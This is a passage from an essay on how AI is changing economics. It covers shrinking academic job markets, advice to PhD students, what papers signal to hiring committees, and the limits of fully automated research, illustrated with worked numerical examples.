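AI may also change which economists do well. Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang combined NBER records with measures of AI-assisted writing and a survey of 227 academic economists. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), where exposure to AI was greater, economists with research assistants had a smaller lead over those without, but senior economists had a larger lead over junior ones. Evidence of an effect on the average economist's output was weak.

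Jiang and Wang's explanation is that AI makes it easier to carry out research, which helps people who lack support, and so makes accumulated expertise more valuable. An invented example shows how one tool can do both. Suppose an economist finishes as many papers a year as they have good ideas, or as many as they have time to carry out, whichever is smaller:

| | Good ideas | Can carry out before AI | Papers before AI | Can carry out with AI | Papers with AI |
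|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has assistants | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| No assistants | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Senior | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Junior | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The gap between economists with and without assistants closes, but a new gap appears between senior and junior economists. Junior economists in the study used AI more heavily than senior ones and were more likely to use agents, so slow adoption by younger people doesn't explain the observed pattern.

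These are correlations, and economists who take up AI may differ from others in other ways. AI-like prose is also a poor indicator of who uses AI for the research itself. Fourie's detector, which may differ from the one Jiang and Wang used, flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use. If the seniority gap is real, its effect on careers depends on who competes with whom. Assistant professors compete with senior economists for journal space, but mostly with each other for jobs.

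### Why there are fewer academic jobs

The academic job market for economists began shrinking before AI agents could do much research. The American Economic Association, which runs the profession's main list of openings, counted 1,570 jobs by late October 2024, 30% fewer than at the same point in 2019 (AEA, 2024). The 440 full-time academic posts in the United States were 32% below the 2022 level. Marginal Revolution's *The evolution of the economics job market* (2025) dates the sudden dip to 2023, when the American labour market was otherwise healthy.

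Listings then fell much more sharply, partly for obvious reasons. By December 2025, total listings were down 20% in a year, full-time American academic posts 33% and federal government posts 71%, according to a summary by the economist John List in Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025). List blamed the federal fall on staff cuts and a government shutdown. The Federal Reserve, perhaps the country's largest employer of economists, had announced in May that it would cut its workforce by 10%.

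Cawley, Perlman and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments*, asked department chairs about the 2025–26 season:

| Highest degree the department offers | Under a hiring freeze | Expected hires of assistant professors per department | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 35% | 0.66 | −0.40 |
| Master's | 28% | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| Bachelor's | 26% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
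| All | 30% | 0.52 | −0.17 |

Only about a third of the chairs that Cawley and colleagues contacted replied. Still, economics departments at universities that train PhDs cut the most, which fits the shocks they list, including lost research grants, a higher tax on large endowments and trouble getting visas for foreign students. These universities tend to depend most on grants and endowments. The same shocks probably reduce PhD admissions and assistant posts, because grants pay for many of both. If fewer papers thank an assistant in 2027, the cause could therefore be AI or reduced funding.

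Comparing economics with other fields helps a little to separate the two. The American Political Science Association's *eJobs Data* (2026) also shows fewer postings in the first half of 2025–26 than a year earlier. Since 2019, recruitment has shrunk faster for economists than for philosophers or linguists, according to the *Financial Times* column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Soumaya Keynes on the bleak labor market for economists* (2026). Philosophers had the same chatbots, so general-purpose AI doesn't explain that difference well. Most of the fall in economics recruitment came too early for coding agents to have caused it, although they suit economics better than philosophy.

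### Three cases for a PhD student

A student who starts a PhD now will look for a job in about 2032 and must decide what to learn without knowing what models will be able to do by then. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (April 2026), the MIT econometrician Isaiah Andrews divided the possibilities into three cases.

In case 1, models do every intellectual task better than people, and skills earn almost nothing. In case 2, models become great at what they could do passably in April, such as coding, writing and proofs, but remain worse than good researchers at other things. Scarce skills that models lack would then pay well, and Andrews thought these might be taste, judgement and the choice of problems. In case 3, progress stops a little above the April level. Even then, people who didn't use the tools fully would be at a major disadvantage. Andrews had found GPT-5.4 Pro substantially better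 than himself at proofs in convex analysis.

Andrews thought case 3 implausible, and the progress since April has made it more so. He argued that case 1 should not play a big role in a student's choice of skills, because every skill has a low return there. Some invented payoffs show where this argument holds:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise coding | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Practise choosing problems | 0 | 8 | 5 |
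| Leave and earn money now | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If case 1 is impossible and the other two are equally likely, choosing problems is worth 6.5 on average, and coding and leaving are worth 4 each. If case 1 has a probability of one half, choosing problems is worth 3.25 and coding 2, but leaving is still worth 4 and becomes the best option. A student can therefore ignore case 1 only if they have already decided to stay. Andrews acknowledged that some people respond to case 1 by earning as much as they can now, and limited his advice to students who want to finish.

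He advised students to experiment with the best models, learn to audit their output, and, from the third year, attend at least one applied lunch and one applied seminar a week to learn what problems empirical researchers actually have. He suspected that he used the tools more aggressively than many students did.

One reason to learn the tools is competition. Andrews argued that standards for hiring, publication and tenure are "set in equilibrium", which means they depend on what everyone else produces. Suppose a university gives tenure to the more productive half of its assistant professors, and six papers is just enough. If the others use AI to write twelve, someone who still writes six loses a job they would have kept if the tools didn't exist.

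If everyone doubles their output, the same people get tenure as before, and the extra papers help only if they are worth reading. Committees could reduce the pressure to publish more by judging each candidate on their three best papers, but this would require someone to read those papers.

### Mathematicians' fears and an economist's optimism

AI has already become great at a central part of mathematicians' work. In the Emory lecture, Goldsmith-Pinkham quoted the mathematician Steve Strogatz, who said in October that some colleagues were exhilarated but most people were probably feeling grief, and that many of them were asking what the point of their work was.

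Goldsmith-Pinkham asked why anyone who expects AI to replace research assistants in economics wouldn't expect it to replace professors too, but is still "an unabashed optimist". The lecture's division of work into production, verification and judgement gives some support for this optimism. AI has mainly made production easier, and the more analyses economists can produce, the more they need people who can tell which are correct and which were worth doing. Adoption is also gradual. In a Census Bureau survey that Goldsmith-Pinkham cites, only about 25% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services, so what employers want will probably change further.

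This optimism depends on someone paying for verification and on beginners becoming good at verification and judgement. Either might not happen. Universities have mostly rewarded people for writing papers, not for checking them, and many economists learned those skills by doing the production work themselves.

### What a paper shows about its author

A hiring committee reads a candidate's main paper partly for its findings and partly as evidence of ability, since weak researchers find it much harder to write a good one. Suppose half of all candidates are strong, and 80% of strong candidates but only 20% of weak ones produce an excellent paper. The author of an excellent paper then has an 80% chance of being strong. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 60%, that chance falls to 61%. The chance that the author of a mediocre paper is strong also falls, from 20% to 11%.

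Disclosure would help committees if candidates were frank about what AI did, but they have reasons not to be. Fourie cites research in which observers thought less of workers who used AI. In Fourie's data, solo authors disclosed AI use slightly more than coauthors did, and the difference disappeared in comparisons of papers by the same economist. The fear of being singled out may therefore not matter much, since it would lead solo authors to disclose less. A note about AI on a coauthored paper doesn't reveal who used it, whereas on a solo paper it can mean only one person.

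Committees can put more weight on evidence that is harder to produce with AI. In a seminar, someone can ask the candidate who wrote the childcare paper what would happen to the estimate if a car plant had opened in the same year. A candidate who let an agent choose the design may struggle to answer. A department could also give candidates an unfamiliar data set and watch them work on it, letting them use AI if they would use it in the job.

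But a department with 300 applicants can do this for perhaps 20 of them. To choose the 20, it still needs something quick to read, and if papers become less informative, it will probably rely more on the candidate's university and the names on the reference letters. That would hurt able people from places that committees don't know, including some who had no assistants and published with AI's help.

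PhD admissions have the same problem earlier in a career. Fourie describes a model by Shaohui Wang in which AI changes both the value of the work that assistants do before a PhD and what that work signals to admissions committees. Clean code used to show that an applicant could program. A professor who has worked with an assistant for a year knows much more, such as whether the assistant notices when a result looks too good. The assistant's job could therefore become more valuable as a test of ability even as the work becomes less valuable to the professor paying for it.

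## What full automation would change

In advising PhD students, Andrews largely set aside the case in which AI does every intellectual task better than people, because no skill would be worth much in that case. People who use research have more reason to consider it. If an AI system could choose questions, design studies, analyse data and judge the results at least as well as the best economists, a minister could ask what a childcare subsidy had done and get a first-rate study the same day, as long as it required only thought and existing data. Studies that need new data, somebody's permission or a political decision would speed up much less.

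### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts of when this could happen differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

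The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A forecaster who gave all these answers would put the overall chance at about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it much sooner. In November they estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. This is a higher bar than the institute's, so the two groups disagree by more than the difference in their dates.

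The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy groups, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and 401 members of the public, run from October 2025 to February 2026. In its "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of research in months or even days. The odds that each group gave to two slower scenarios, listed in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), leave about 14% for rapid progress among economists, 16% among AI experts, 13% among the accurate forecasters, and 18% among the public.

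Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

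But some of the biggest misses were in mathematics and programming, where answers are far easier to check than a causal claim about childcare. The earliest forecasts are also unstable. Lifland and colleagues changed theirs mainly because of one report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November.

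### Studying what nobody has studied

Full automation would make some very large projects possible. The political economist Andy Hall suggests in Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution* that one person could direct many AI agents to trace every provision of the American tax code to its origin, through all the debates and committee reports, or to build a database of electoral rules in more than 100 democracies. An AI could also evaluate thousands of local policies too minor to interest an economist who needs publications.

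The effects of many of those policies would still be impossible to measure well. Suppose a town tries its own childcare subsidy, and the AI compares employment among 200 eligible mothers there and 200 in a similar town. If about half of the mothers have jobs, the estimated effect has a standard error of 5 percentage points even if the towns are a perfect match, so the comparison would usually miss an effect of 3 points. If the AI found 50 such pairs of towns and pooled them, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points. That would give a good estimate of the average effect of the 50 subsidies, but still very little information about the effect in any one town.

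Predictions of total output vary widely. Hall's *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* discusses a 100-fold increase in knowledge. By the bottleneck formula, that would require people to do no more than 1% of the work a study takes now. The essay is part of a series funded by OpenAI, though the publisher keeps editorial control. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios in which AI does all the nonphysical work, doubling scientific output in some fields and raising it 15-fold in computer science and statistics.

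### Research on request

Most academic research is speculative. Researchers guess what might be useful, spend months or years on it, and publish it without knowing whether anyone will read it. In *What will AI do to (p)research?*, Gans calls this "presearch" and argues that it makes sense only because looking up an answer takes far less effort than working one out. If AI made doing research easier than searching for existing answers, people could wait until they had a problem and then commission the study.

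Gans had just tried this on a small scale. He gave OpenAI's o1-pro an old idea about whether time travellers could profit from financial markets and had a nearly finished short paper in about an hour. *Economics Letters* accepted it after one round of review.

Suppose a study costs C, there is a 5% chance that someone will need it, and not having it ready then costs D. Doing the study in advance always costs C. Waiting costs 0.05 × (C + D) on average, because neither cost arises unless someone needs the study. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if D is less than 19 times C.

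| | C | D | Cost of working ahead | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, who take two years | $50,000 | $2 million | $50,000 | $102,500 |
| AI, which takes three hours | $10 | $100 | $10 | $5.50 |

In the second row, Gans is right, and speculative papers lose their purpose. But a survey of mothers taken before the subsidy starts is more like the first row, whoever analyses it, because nobody can run it once the subsidy has started. Much speculative research might therefore turn into collecting data that someone may need later.

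People also learn what to ask from speculative research. A minister who has never considered that nurseries might respond to a subsidy by raising their fees will not order a study of it. The AI could raise the possibility unprompted, but it would have to do some speculative research first to know whether it was worth raising.

### Findings that keep changing

An AI could also rerun the childcare study whenever the labour survey released new figures. In *Merging LLMs and economics research*, Cowen (2026) discusses the workflow that Schwartz and colleagues used to reproduce and extend articles, and expects that in some cases the paper will eventually "just fade" into the background. Readers might then consult a current estimate, with its data and code, instead of a six-year-old article.

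Constantly updating estimates makes false positives more likely. If a subsidy for parents has no effect and the system tests all the data so far at the 5% level every quarter, the chance of at least one significant result in five years is about 25%. Statisticians can correct for this with stricter thresholds, but real effects then take longer to confirm. Parents also can't plan around a subsidy that changes every quarter, so somebody has to decide when an estimate is reliable enough to act on.

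### What would still bind

Even with full automation, toddlers' adult earnings would take decades to observe, so an AI could only forecast them. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen to employment if a government introduces a subsidy.

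Even a correct forecast of employment under a subsidy may not reveal the subsidy's effect, because governments might introduce subsidies when employment is already rising. Alexander describes a possible solution, which is to forecast employment under every combination of the relevant conditions and compare the forecasts that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but not for an AI. The method still fails if the list leaves out a condition that matters, such as a new car plant.

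The institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to measure how well AI predicts causes. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which no one can do with a country.

Research also takes up the time of the people it studies. Suppose a country has a million mothers of young children, and 10,000 studies a year each interview 1,000 of them for half an hour. The average mother would give ten interviews a year, or five hours of her time, and many would probably start refusing.

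Confidential records raise a similar problem. Suppose an AI is allowed to see only averages, and learns that the 20 mothers in a village earn $30,000 on average and that the 19 who are not doctors earn $28,000. It can then calculate that the doctor earns 20 × 30,000 − 19 × 28,000 = $68,000. Statistical offices therefore have to restrict requests for averages, and the restrictions would matter more if AI systems were making these requests for millions of studies.

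Other limits come from disagreements about values. Suppose a subsidy gives 100 poor families $1,000 each and costs 100 rich families $1,200 each. Together the families lose $20,000. If a dollar for a poor family counts 1.5 times as much as one for a rich family, the policy produces a net gain worth $30,000. An AI might argue for one weighting better than any philosopher could, but a democratic government would still need voters to accept it. Choosing what to study also involves values. *Field Theory* (2026), an essay on AI and social science, describes the discipline's focus on the people most affected by technological change as a distinctive strength.

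Finally, someone has to act on the results. Alexander says it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. Furman expects that even a heavily automated Council of Economic Advisers would need staff to talk constantly with other officials and outside economists, both to test their ideas and to persuade people.

### Many studies, one blind spot

If one excellent model did most of the research, its mistakes would turn up in most of the research. Averaging many studies would not help much. Suppose the studies are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Then n studies are worth only this many independent ones:

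n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors in AI studies have a correlation of 0.1, 100 studies are equivalent to about 9 independent ones and 1,000 to 9.9, and the equivalent number can never exceed 10. Human economists share errors too, since they read the same textbooks, but their errors are probably less correlated because they differ in training, politics and experience.

Human reviewers may also share the AI's blind spot. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest a shared error, though one failed forecast is weak evidence because events with a 5% chance do happen.

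### Who chooses the questions

A company that runs nurseries might commission a study of whether they help mothers find work but never one of whether they are good for children. Even if every study it published were flawless, the public would get a one-sided picture. Cheap research partly corrects this, since a parents' group could commission the missing study for $10. But if the company and the group used the same AI system, its builder would influence both studies through the data the system can access and the questions it rates as interesting. When Fujimura rewrote one system's instructions, nearly all of its candidate questions changed from computing to societal problems.

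Researchers may also adapt their questions to the AI that decision-makers use. Gans's *A Quest for AI Knowledge* models an AI that fills in answers between established findings. Scientists ignore the AI when it is weak. When it is moderately capable, they "work to the AI" by choosing less novel questions that stay within its range. They clearly become more ambitious only when it is very capable. If the model is right, the loss of novelty would be worse on the way to full automation than after it.

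Jessica Hullman expects AI to favour robust but possibly boring results over ones that inspire the imagination, unless people deliberately intervene. She thinks this may be more tolerable in machine learning, where small improvements are normal, but is less sure about sociology and social psychology, where findings often matter because they differ from what people expected.

A group of prominent mathematicians, including Terence Tao, said in a September statement that AI's effect on their field would depend largely on the people who control the technology. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, replies that they give no argument for this, and that their own willingness to adapt probably matters more. Mathematicians could, for example, promote colleagues who explain theorems that AI has already proved. Economists could likewise reward work on neglected questions. Cowen's reply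 is a good one about careers, but changing whom economists promote wouldn't change a model's defaults.

### When people react to the findings

People can make a finding out of date by acting on it. Gans's time-travel paper relies on an extreme case, in which traders who know tomorrow's prices trade on them until no profit is left.

Suppose an AI forecasts how much more nursery workers will earn than shop workers next year. If nobody retrains, the gap will be 20%. But each percentage point in the published forecast persuades enough people to retrain as nursery workers to reduce the gap by one point:

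actual gap = 20 − published forecast

Suppose an AI forecasts a labour-market gap that would be 20 if nobody retrained, and each point it forecasts prompts enough retraining to close the gap by one point. If the AI publishes 20, so many people retrain that the gap disappears. If it then corrects its forecast to 0, nobody retrains and the gap is 20. A forecast of 10 comes true, because 20 − 10 = 10. The AI therefore has to predict how people will react to its own forecast. That requires data on past reactions, which may be a poor guide once people rely on the AI much more than before.

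### Whether economists would still need economics

In *The Marginal Revolution*, Cowen (2026) expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits, even if today's economists cannot foresee most of them. But he also predicts that AI will automate marginalism and "drain" it from most economists' intuitions, while new methods arrive at "flood-like speeds". Marginalism, the habit of asking what one more unit of something costs and is worth, has been central to economics since the 1870s. A mother thinks this way when she compares an extra hour's pay with the price of an extra hour of childcare. Cowen finds this future disturbing but wonders whether those intuitions were ever very strong.

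The economist Lynne Kiesling disagrees with him in Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*. She treats AI as a change in relative prices. As coding, literature searches and standard analyses get cheaper, what AI does not supply becomes more valuable, including judgement, an understanding of institutions, and local or tacit knowledge that is hard to write down. Marginal reasoning then becomes more important, because economists have to work out what is scarce now. She hopes for a revival of work on institutions, including how organisations adapt and how authority works within them, questions that are hard to capture in a spreadsheet.

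They can both be right, since trade-offs could matter as much as ever while AI does the reasoning about them. Under full automation, though, good judgement would no longer be scarce, and Kiesling's argument would depend on what the AI doesn't know. A nursery manager might know that parents avoid the subsidy because they fear one question on the form. That knowledge would be valuable, but the manager would have it, not an economist. AI can collect some of it by interviewing people or, as Kiesling points out, by reading contracts and meeting transcripts. Gans doubts that judgement will ever stop being scarce, and after his year of fast research he expected it to remain important even if language models improved greatly.

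A third view is that institutions will determine the pace of change, however capable AI becomes. In October, Irwin and Brown (2026) wrote in *Robot economists' rise* that AI's ability to do economic research had far outpaced people's understanding of how to deploy and oversee it. According to EconoTimes, Alex Imas and colleagues think the timing of AI's effects on the economy could depend on how soon it crosses two thresholds: competence at individual tasks and coordination within firms.

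Todd's review gives this view some support. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Those effects may just be delayed, and a more capable AI could also take over some of the coordination. However, it could not take over from a parliament that votes on the childcare budget once a year.
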